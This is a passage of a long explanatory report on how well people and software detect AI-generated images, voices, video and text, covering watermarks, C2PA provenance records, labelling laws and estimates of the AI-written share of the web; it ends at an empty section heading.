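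If the viewers had no bias, their d′ fell from 1.1 to 0.2, so they lost most of their ability to tell AI images from real photographs. But the percentages appear to be hit rates, so d′ also depends on how often the same people wrongly flagged real photographs. If they wrongly flagged 30% throughout, their d′ fell from 1.1 to 0.6, and 54% would still be clearly better than guessing. Das describes 54% as close to chance, which is right only if people also flagged nearly half of the real photographs. With any constant false-alarm rate, d′ fell by about 0.45, so it is more certain that people got worse than that they are now close to guessing.

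Generators from the same period can also differ widely in how often people recognise their images as AI-made. Participants in the landscape and interiors test recognised 64% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*) collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people in a much larger online quiz, and 62% of the judgements were correct.

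*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports, by contrast, that people could usually tell AI portraits from real photographs. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits from a pool of 70 real photographs, 70 images by ChatGPT-4o and 70 by Google's Imagen 3, all assembled in July 2025. The average score was 85% and the median 90%. Participants most often said they relied on a painting-like appearance, texture or intuition. Among those using phones, people who relied on these cues scored slightly higher than those who didn't.

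*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with that. 165 people judged pictures of men and women, some real and some from Midjourney v7, another 2025 model, and were right 54% of the time.

The main difference is probably how the experimenters chose the fakes. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept only the most realistic results, since many of the others still looked artificial. He acknowledges that this biases the test but argues that people who post AI portraits select images in a similar way. Even among the selected pictures, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Kim and Kim used a procedure meant to make high-fidelity copies of real portraits, but the prevalence of the "painting-like" cue suggests that many of their images had a recognisable style.

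The tests also used different generators, photographs and volunteers, so they cannot show how much of the 31-point gap comes from selection alone. Showing the same people both the first output and the best of ten from one generator would measure the effect of selection.

The table below gives the rates behind three of these results. The first row's figures come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which analyzes public data that appear to be from the same portrait experiment. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from rates averaged across all viewers.

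| Experiment | Synthetic items caught | Real items wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Pavão, hand-picked images | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |

The gap between the first two columns of figures cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV). The TV between the portraits and real photographs was therefore at least 0.70, so a generator from mid-2025 could still be far from perfect imitation. The small gaps in the other two rows do not show that those fakes were close to perfect, because viewers may have missed clues.

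Accuracy also varies widely between viewers. Kim and Kim found that it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones, and by 0.2 among people using computers. The gap between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old is therefore about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. Participants chose their own devices, so the screen may not have caused the difference, and the computer group included few older people.

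### Voices, images and text compared

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. Six studies, with 916 participants in total, reported that people could tell AI content from real content. The other seven drew no clear conclusion.

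Several studies tested people under more than one condition, so the review contains 34 estimates of accuracy. Only eight were significantly above 50%. These were all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text. Ramos concludes that people find synthetic voices easiest to recognise and synthetic text hardest. One explanation is that artificial speech can still contain small errors of timing, pitch or rhythm that have no equivalent in ordinary prose.

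The ranking is plausible, but the method exaggerates the differences. Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of participants and ignored how many items each participant judged. Under this rule, a study with 20 participants needs an accuracy of at least 72% to count as better than chance. More than half of the text studies had fewer than 25 participants, often surgeons or lecturers reading documents from their own field. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the result did not count as above chance because there were only two participants.

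The justification for the rule is that two gifted readers prove little about everyone else, however many statements they read. But under this rule a small study can almost never show that people can do the task, so the 26 estimates that failed to meet it do not show that people were guessing.

Larger studies of text give a better idea of the difficulty, but their results differ. In one, 600 online workers could not distinguish AI text from human text. In another, 565 people did no better than chance at judging whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans. But 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a person or AI wrote short narratives 66% of the time. This may be because language models wrote less natural Hungarian than English, though the review does not test this.

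Ramos also lists several gaps in the search. It covered one database, Scopus, which may miss preprints and fast-moving work in computer science. It returned 22,541 records in order of relevance, and Ramos stopped after 1,200 because the last hundred contained nothing eligible. The review omits both Pavão's experiment and the portrait study that found 85% accuracy. Because the review uses overall accuracy, it cannot separate people who could not see a difference from people who saw one but leaned towards answering "real".

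### Voice clones, video and live conversation

Listeners can mistake a voice clone for a human voice, and for the particular person it imitates. The largest voice study in Ramos's review, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025), tested both with 294 listeners. They judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised the clones only about 60% of the time.

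The 80% figure is more relevant to scams in which a fraudster phones a grandmother and pretends to be her grandson, because she is listening for whether the voice is his, not whether it is synthetic. However, the participants were comparing strangers' voices. A grandmother has heard her grandson's voice for decades and knows what he would normally say, so she might do better, unless panic and a bad line make her do worse.

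The other two voice studies in the review were smaller. In one, 50 British listeners could not reliably tell clones from genuine recordings under certain conditions. In the other, 36 Korean listeners identified the type of voice correctly 75% of the time.

The evidence on video is older. Cooke and colleagues presented participants with material from publicly available tools in a format that resembled a social media feed. Accuracy was 51% on silent video, 54% on sound alone and 55% on video with sound. Sound itself seems to have helped, because accuracy on the same 30 videos rose from 51% without it to 56% with it. Participants also did slightly better with languages they spoke fluently.

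When a video had synthetic pictures but authentic sound, people recognised it as partly synthetic 43% of the time, compared with 49% when the sound was synthetic too. Listening for signs of fake audio may therefore not expose a fake video of a public figure, since a forger may be using a real speech. Cooke and colleagues warned that people's performance might already be worse than they had measured, because generators were improving quickly. Accuracy on video was already close to chance before the improvements of 2025 and 2026, so it had little room to fall.

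In a live conversation, people can ask questions to help them spot an AI, which they can't do with a finished clip. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants exchange text messages with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is about chance. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which was given no persona, 21% of the time.

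The participants were right in only 27% of the conversations with GPT-4.5. If they had noticed no difference between it and a person, they would have been right about half the time. They did notice a difference, but they mistook the model's manner for a sign of humanity.

GPT-4.5 passed far less often when its instructions didn't give it a persona. Models have become much more capable since then, but testing today's models with equally careful instructions would be better evidence than extrapolating from their general abilities. The conversations were also only five minutes long, while a romance fraud lasts weeks, which gives the victim more messages to judge but also gives the fraudster more time to build trust.

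### Learning to read the clues correctly

People also mistake some synthetic faces for real ones. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used pictures from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network released in 2021. Without training, ordinary participants identified only 30% or 31% of the synthetic faces as synthetic. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 41%.

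Viewers judge some synthetic faces to be human more often than they do real ones, an effect earlier researchers had called hyperrealism. This is probably because this kind of generator produces faces close to the statistical average. Average faces feel familiar, and people take that familiarity as a sign that the face is real.

This is more encouraging than a score of exactly 50%, because a consistent mistake can be corrected. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to attend to their general impression of a face. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists the six qualities they used: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The synthetic faces tended to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than the real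 ones.

All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training. Mean accuracy nearly doubled, and some participants had almost perfect scores. Dawel and colleagues ruled out practice as the explanation with a control study in which people took the test twice without training. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online with new participants. UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports an improvement of nearly 30 per cent in under an hour. The team described this improvement as just as large as the original one, which makes sense only if the figure is in percentage points.

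Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about chance or below, so the doubling is less dramatic than it sounds. The result also covers only one family of generators, now several years old. Dawel told ANU that her team still has to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators, and that it is working on making the benefits last.

The training may not carry over completely. Dawel and colleagues argue that general impressions may be a more durable defence than visible flaws, because these impressions reflect biases inherent in generative AI. But a forger who knows about a bias can get around it by generating a hundred faces and choosing a lopsided one. Pavão's hand-picked images show how effective such selection can be. The training would still be useful against careless forgers and automated accounts, which might be the majority.

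Training people to look for visible flaws has had more mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which examples of flaws, along with feedback after every answer, improved accuracy by about 10%. In another, three kinds of training produced accuracy of around 60%, compared with 51% in an untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gray and colleagues' own five-minute lesson pointed out features such as a middle tooth or an odd hairline. Particle.news' *Five-Minute Training Improves Detection of AI-Generated Faces, Study Finds* reports that the lesson raised the score on synthetic faces to 51% for ordinary participants and 64% for super-recognisers. The two groups gained about equally, which suggests that super-recognisers had been relying on something other than the flaws in the lesson.

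People with an exceptional talent for recognising faces are only slightly better than others at spotting AI faces. In a test from early 2026, 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people judged a set of faces after researchers had removed any with obvious flaws. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that the ordinary participants did slightly better than chance, and the super-recognisers did slightly better than the ordinary participants. Some ordinary participants beat super-recognisers. Gilbert wrote that the result suggested the skill was not easy to train or learn. Five months later, a team that included two of the same researchers, Amy Dawel and James Dunn, reported that it had successfully trained all of its participants.

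A person who is good at recognising AI-generated faces is not necessarily good at recognising AI-generated voices, according to *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. An organisation that wanted staff to screen every kind of content would probably need different specialists, or at least separate training, for each kind.

Training can also improve judgement without helping people catch many more fakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes an experiment in which 32 US intelligence analysts made a total of 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mostly because accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. If half the images were real, accuracy on AI images rose by about 4 points.

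The lesson mainly taught the analysts to stop calling genuine photographs fake. That may be the more valuable gain for an intelligence agency, which loses evidence when it discards a genuine photograph. It does little to help a member of the public who receives a convincing fake.

Sometimes a warning seems to help as much as training. Ramos includes a study in which 21 women conversed with virtual avatars controlled by either a person or an AI. When researchers told them beforehand that the partner might be an AI, they identified it correctly 85% of the time. Without the warning, they were right 52% of the time when asked afterwards. Both figures are rough because there were so few participants. Even if all 21 women took part in both conditions, the margins of error would run from about 65% to 95% with the warning and from about 32% to 71% without it.

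A warning could plausibly help in a conversation, where a suspicious person can ask a trick question or listen for an odd delay, but it cannot add information to a finished photograph. In earlier research that Kim and Kim summarise, neither raising people's awareness nor offering them money made them better at recognising deepfake videos. Cooke and colleagues likewise found that prior knowledge of synthetic media made almost no difference. People who knew a lot about it scored 52%, and people who had never heard of it scored 51%.

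### How test conditions affect the scores

Participants in these experiments know that some of what they see is fake, so they almost certainly do better than they would in ordinary life, where most people look at a picture because it is funny or alarming and never ask where it came from. The avatar study suggests that knowing this can make a large difference in conversation.

Participants also look at each picture for longer than people scrolling through a feed usually do. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* describes an experiment that controlled how long each picture stayed on the screen. People were right about AI images 72% of the time after one second, 77% after five and 80% after ten. Pavão's participants took about seven seconds per picture on average, and their quick answers were close to random. Some tests allow unlimited time or give feedback after each answer,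 which inflates the scores further.

Testing people without context mainly makes them look worse at spotting AI content than they are. A test usually removes the account name, the caption, the comments and any chance to search for the same event elsewhere, so people who would normally check these things can't. But context can also mislead. A cloned voice is more convincing when the caller knows who the victim's boss is and what the victim is working on, so a test without context may underestimate how vulnerable people are to a well-prepared fraud.

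Experiments usually show an even mix of real and fake items, and participants who expect many fakes will flag more items. They will therefore have more hits and more false alarms than they would online if they rarely expected a fake. In principle d′ should not change, because the clues are the same and only the threshold has moved, but the practical value of a suspicion changes greatly.

The average participant in the portrait experiment caught 85% of fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of real photographs. If half of all portraits were fake, about 86% of the portraits a viewer with these rates flagged would be fake. If only one portrait in a hundred were fake, the same viewer looking at 10,000 portraits would catch 85 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 1,400 real photographs, so only about 6% of the flagged portraits would be fake. Someone who called everything real would be 99% accurate and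 catch no fakes. A viewer can therefore score well on a test with equal numbers of real and fake portraits and still be nearly useless as a filter where fakes are rare. The same viewer would do well where fakes are common, as they may be among the profile pictures of accounts that send unsolicited messages.

People's scores can depend on how the fakes were chosen. If a test uses hand-picked images, people do worse than they would on a random sample of what generators produce. But a random sample overstates how well they would do against a forger who makes many images and uses only the best. Most tests also use strangers' faces and invented scenes. Imitating a well-known politician should be harder because viewers know the politician's face and manner, although real photographs or recordings give the generator more to copy.

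Finally, generators keep changing while experiments are being run and published. The portraits that people recognised 85% of the time date from July 2025, the StyleGAN3 faces come from a generator released in 2021, and the videos date from 2024 or earlier. Where a newer generator has removed the clues that participants relied on, the published score overstates how well people can recognise its output. But people also pick up new clues as they see more synthetic content, so their ability to recognise it need not decline steadily.

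## Tests of detectors, watermarks and provenance records

Software can pick up statistical traces that people cannot see or hear. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared a detector with 1,768 listeners on recordings from 138 speech-synthesis methods. The detector was right 94.5% of the time, while the listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine recordings. In a smaller round in 2021, listeners had recognised 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the genuine recordings. The paper concludes that people have become more sceptical rather than worse at hearing fakes. But scepticism alone would have made them catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell fake from genuine, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so the newer fakes were probably harder to hear as well.

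In other tests from 2026, detectors' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to no better than guessing. Much of this variation comes from differences in how closely the test material resembled the detector's training data.

### How detectors learn

To train a detector, a developer shows a neural network many thousands of items labelled real or synthetic and adjusts the network after each error. The detector then gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and usually flags anything above 0.5. Some of the patterns it detects come from the way generators work. For example, many image generators make a small picture and enlarge it, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels.

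Detectors can also learn irrelevant differences between the real and generated images they are trained on. In GenImage, a widely used collection, most of the real photographs had been JPEG-compressed and the generated images had not. A detector could score well on GenImage by recognising compression, then fail on a social network that compresses every image. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduces this bias by compressing the generated images too.

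The effect of compression on detectors is hard to predict, even when the detectors need no training. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a method that runs a picture through part of an image generator and measures how much the picture changes, since generated pictures tend to change less. Heavy compression lowered the AUC from 0.825 to 0.776 with one measure of change but raised it from 0.740 to 0.762 with another.

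Detectors do worse on images from newer generators. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, along with an equal number of real images. Most of the detectors scored close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Three caught at most 0.2% of the generated images because they called almost everything real. Lowering the threshold for calling an image generated would not have made these three accurate, because their scores barely ranked generated images above real ones.

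The detectors improved sharply when Ding and colleagues retrained them on 12,660 images from the same collection. The best published designs reached 87.1% accuracy, and the team's new one reached 88.5%. It caught 87.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real images, so the total variation distance (TV) between the real and fake halves of the collection is at least 0.77. Current generators therefore seem to leave plenty of detectable traces, though some of the difference may come from how the team gathered the images.

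The detectors generalized poorly. The new detector scored only 69.8% and 68.3% on two other recent collections. A developer can update a detector for a new generator after obtaining samples of its output, but a forger who uses the generator before then has a head start.

### Images from the laboratory and from the internet

By 2024, detectors already performed much worse in real use than in laboratory tests. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes that year. Much of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. Nine freely available detectors had scored well on collections their developers chose, but on this material their average AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.55 for video, from nearly 1 to 0.51 for audio, and from 0.97 to 0.54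 for images.

Commercial detectors did better, and the best correctly classified about 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would get at least 90% right, but they infer this from how often their own labellers agreed, and those labellers could search for the original source. The audio score is probably too high, because the team used commercial detectors to help label recordings it could not classify otherwise. But people mostly submitted items they found puzzling, so the collection is harder to classify than an ordinary feed.

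Detectors have since improved only modestly on those images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 for a newer detector, compared with 0.90 for the best commercial one in 2024. The difference is within the margin of error.

The strongest image-detection results of 2026 come from a contest described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). The test used images from 42 generators, and half of the images were damaged by up to five successive distortions such as blur, noise and compression. The winning team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, averaged an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. If the scores followed bell curves, a detector with those averages that wrongly flagged 1% of real images would catch about 95% of the clean fakes but only 65% of the distorted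 ones. The ninth-placed team scored 0.995 on clean images and 0.834 on distorted ones.

The winners combined six large networks and trained them on millions of images, including some they had bought from commercial generators. That is a sensible way to build a detector, but it makes the contest a weaker test of how well detectors work on generators they weren't trained on.

Two members of the winning team then helped build a harder test, *WildAIGC-Bench*. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news events and fact-checks to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors and AI models, but not the contest winner. One detector they trained themselves averaged 95% on eight earlier collections but scored 60.6% on this one.

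General-purpose AI models did best, although they were not built for this task. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash came first. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs, for an average accuracy of 79.2% across the two classes. Such models can also use information about events. Another model, Kimi-K3, labelled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

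Most of the detectors and models accepted both versions in 17 of 20 pairs of original and slightly edited photographs. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No detector or model both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

The collection contains only fakes that somebody exposed, so it may leave out the most convincing ones. The AI models' training data may also include some of the famous examples, which would inflate their scores.

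### Speech, video and text

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems and found much weaker results than the 94.5% in the listening experiment. Speech detectors are usually measured by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four of the eight were at 47% or worse.

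MP3 compression raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while added white noise lowered it to 17.4%. But Sharma and Wang processed only the synthetic recordings, so a detector could have used the noise itself to identify them. The experiment therefore does not show how well detectors would work on a phone network that degrades genuine and synthetic speech alike.

Forgers have simpler methods, such as adding background music. In the 2024 collection, background music cut the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%, even after they were trained on similar material. The drop was mostly because the detectors missed more fakes.

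Among the commercial detectors tested on that collection, those for video scored lowest, and fake videos have become much better since. Communications of the ACM's *Is It Real, or Is It AI?* describes a television advertisement that one director made in three days, for $400 in fees, with Veo 3, a video generator Google released in May 2025. The 2024 detectors did worst on videos in which only some faces were fake or the forger had altered something other than a face. Many of them were designed on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that the signs of forgery are in the face.

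Text may be the reverse, harder for people to judge than for software. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested commercial detectors on passages by people and by language models. The best detector, Pangram, almost never mislabeled either kind of passage, even when the passages were short or "humanizer" programs had reworded them. Detectors probably rely on chatbots' helpful style, so text from a model trained to imitate one person's posts would be harder to detect.

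### People and AI models on legal evidence

Small claims often depend on a photograph of a cracked screen or a spoiled meal. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used six generators to imitate each of 200 genuine photographs of this kind. They showed 136 people without forensic training 20 images each, and showed all 1,400 images to four AI models.

The people were right 64.8% of the time and mistook real photographs for fakes about as often as they mistook fakes for real ones. The models never classified a real photograph as fake, but they detected only 44% of the fakes on average. They detected 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator, while people detected 48.5%. Three purpose-built detectors from between 2020 and 2023 detected between 0% and 9% of the fakes overall.

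In Tan and colleagues' test, people were poor at spotting images from the hardest generator, but better than guessing. They flagged 48.5% of its images as fake, compared with 35.8% of real photographs. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 0.3, where 0 is guessing. Tan and colleagues call the 48.5% indistinguishable from chance, which is too pessimistic because people flagged real photographs less often.

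The models did poorly partly because of their threshold for calling an image fake. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with the model's stated confidence to rank the images by how fake they seemed. Gemini-3-Flash ranked a random fake above a random photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. The model could distinguish fakes from photographs better than its verdicts alone showed, but it called an image synthetic only when the evidence was very strong.

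People and models also failed on different images. People rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. They did better when a scene made no sense. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast beside fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve that. All four models accepted it, and GPT-5.1's output listed the picture's natural-looking textures and lighting as a reason. The majority of people were right and the majority of models wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on another 15.2%.

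Adding more models would help less than adding people. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors had been independent.

### False alarms at scale

Even a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags only 5% of real items can produce many false alarms when most uploads are real. Suppose a platform runs it on 1,000 uploads, of which 100 are synthetic. It flags 95 of the synthetic uploads and 45 of the 900 real ones, so about one flag in three is wrong. At the same rates, a platform with ten million uploads a day would wrongly flag 450,000 real ones daily.

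The table applies the same calculation to error rates from the tests above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Wrong flags if 10% are synthetic | Wrong flags if 1% are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 5% | 32% | 84% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, circulating images | 60% | 1.6% | 19% | 72% |
| FakeVLM, a specialised model, circulating images | 67% | 50% | 87% | 99% |
| Best published detector, recent speech | 71% | 29% | 79% | 98% |

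If 10% of items are synthetic, the detector in the example could flag only about 0.6% of real items if no more than one in twenty of its flags were to be wrong. Few tests are large enough to establish a rate that low. The four models with a perfect record on legal photographs were tested on only 200 real images, so their true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

A platform can still use an imperfect detector to choose what its staff look at first. It needs a detector with far fewer false alarms if it removes content automatically or publicly labels photographs as fake. Watermarks and provenance records avoid many of these false alarms because software looks for a mark that somebody added on purpose.

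### One photograph under the C2PA standard

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The records are publicly called Content Credentials. Suppose a press photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard.

1. Capture: the camera calculates a fingerprint of the picture and puts it in a small file called a manifest, along with the time and the device. On a camera without the feature, or with the feature switched off, the record never begins.
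2. Signing: the camera signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate in which the maker vouches for that key. If the maker later revokes the certificate, or the viewer's software does not recognise the maker, the record may no longer count as trusted.
3. Editing: the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program keeps the camera's manifest, adds one that lists the crop, and signs the result. A program without support may discard the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture. A screenshot starts a new file with no history.
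4. Upload: the newspaper posts the picture on a social network, which shrinks and compresses it. Many platforms delete attached data at this point. If the platform kept the old manifest without signing a new one, the fingerprint would no longer match.
5. Display: the platform has to check the signatures and show the result. A viewer learns nothing if the app has no symbol for it, or hides the information behind a menu that nobody opens.

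If any step in passing along a picture's provenance record fails, an authentic picture looks like any other. A publisher can make the record easier to recover by storing a copy in an online database and giving the picture an invisible watermark that points to that copy, but this helps only viewers whose software looks it up.

The signing step has already failed in practice. In 2025, a photographer found that he could use the multiple-exposure function on a Nikon Z6III to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, so genuine photographs also lost their trusted status.

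Support for provenance records among device makers is growing but patchy. Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon have since offered them on some professional models. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches them to every picture taken with its camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds them to pictures edited with its AI tools, but not to ordinary photos. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft attach records to images from their generators.

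### SynthID, a watermark in use

Google's SynthID puts a watermark into the content itself, so deleting the metadata does not remove it. For pictures, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and a second network checks for them. Google designed the pattern to survive ordinary cropping and compression. According to Communications of the ACM, Google had reportedly marked more than ten billion items by mid-2025.

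A flood picture made with Google's generator would therefore probably reach a social network with its watermark intact. The platform or the viewer would still have to run the right detection software to find it. A negative result proves little, since other generators use different marks or none. Tan and colleagues also say the mark is easy to remove by passing the picture through a local AI model that repaints it slightly.

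Visible watermarks are easier to remove. In an example from Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 rejected a fake picture of a train because it had a logo from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. After they cropped out the logo, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by an average of 45 percentage points.

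### Whether platforms show the labels

Platforms have promised to label AI content, but audits in 2025 found that they mostly did not. In October, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice they had to click on the description to find.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit that autumn. Its reporters posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and only about 30% received a label. Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators. In many cases the AI tools had supplied the information needed for a label, so the platforms failed more at maintaining and displaying that information than at detecting AI content.

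Labels can also mislead when they appear. In 2024, photographers complained that Instagram was labelling real photographs "Made with AI" after minor retouching, because the editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is harder to dispute but tells viewers less. YouTube and TikTok also ask users to declare realistic AI content, which forgers have no reason to do.

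### Labelling duties in force

Most of the audits took place before the main Western laws applied, so they do not show what platforms and AI companies do under a legal duty.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. Under an agreement that EU negotiators reached in May, companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of generators already on the market. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it, though the rules are lighter for art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 does not itself require social networks to preserve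 or show the marks.

China's rules, which have applied since 1 September 2025, go further. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's data and, where content could mislead people, add a label they can see or hear. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users if they find it. If a platform finds only other signs of AI generation, it must mark the item as suspected synthetic content.

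The start date of California's AI Transparency Act was postponed to 2 August 2026. The law covers companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free tool that recognises their own output. The law does not cover text. Large platforms must begin showing provenance data in January 2027, and manufacturers must give new cameras and phones an option to record it from 2028.

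These duties should lead large companies to mark more of their output and should bring more visible labels in China and California. They will have the least effect on somebody who downloads an open model, removes its watermarking code and posts from an anonymous account. Platforms will still depend on detectors and on people who check the source for that person's output.

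## Observations of AI content on the internet

Experiments and detector tests measure whether people or software can recognise a fake they are shown, but not how often they encounter one online. Published estimates of the synthetic share of the internet range from about 1% to 74%, largely because they measure different things.

The amount of AI content online can mean the share of new content that is synthetic, the share of what people see that is synthetic, or the share that deceives somebody. If a company generates 10,000 product pages that nobody opens, AI's share of new content rises but its share of what people see does not. "Shrimp Jesus", a genre of AI images that combined Jesus with crustaceans, reached a mass audience in 2024 but presumably deceived very few people. A single fake clip of a senator can deceive millions of people while adding almost nothing to the volume of synthetic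 content.

### New and old web pages

Researchers have measured text on web pages more thoroughly than any other kind of content. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, ran three commercial AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI had written most of the text in 36% of new articles. The share reached 48% after two years and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that the share stopped growing because AI-written articles do badly in search results.

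*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) reported a lower figure, even though it also counted text that people had written with AI's help. The researchers sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph on each. By the end of that period, their detector classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Their sample was not limited to articles, and companies that publish articles to attract customers probably use AI more than the average website.

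A 2025 report cited by UC Davis gives a much higher estimate, finding AI-generated content on 74% of 900,000 new web pages. That figure includes any page with some AI text, so a page with one generated paragraph counts the same as a wholly generated one. As Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI, so the result depends on how much AI text a researcher requires before counting an article as AI-generated.

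*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that 24% of pages on the web, which includes decades of older pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

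This growth is compatible with Graphite's plateau. Suppose 10% of existing pages contain AI text, half of all new pages do, and new pages replace a fifth of the web each year. The share of all pages with AI text then rises by 8 percentage points in the first year and 6.4 in the second, even though the share among new pages stays at half. But this doesn't explain why growth sped up. People may be using AI to rewrite old pages, or to write kinds of pages that Graphite did not count.

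*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share of English pages at 33% a month later. Both teams used the same detector, a free version of Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text and corrected for AI pages that the detector misses. They calculate that without those steps, the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages.

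Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center, which published their work, cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random subset. In 2022, Europol forecast a share of 90% by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). All the shares reported here except the 74% are well below that forecast.

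### How detector errors change the estimates

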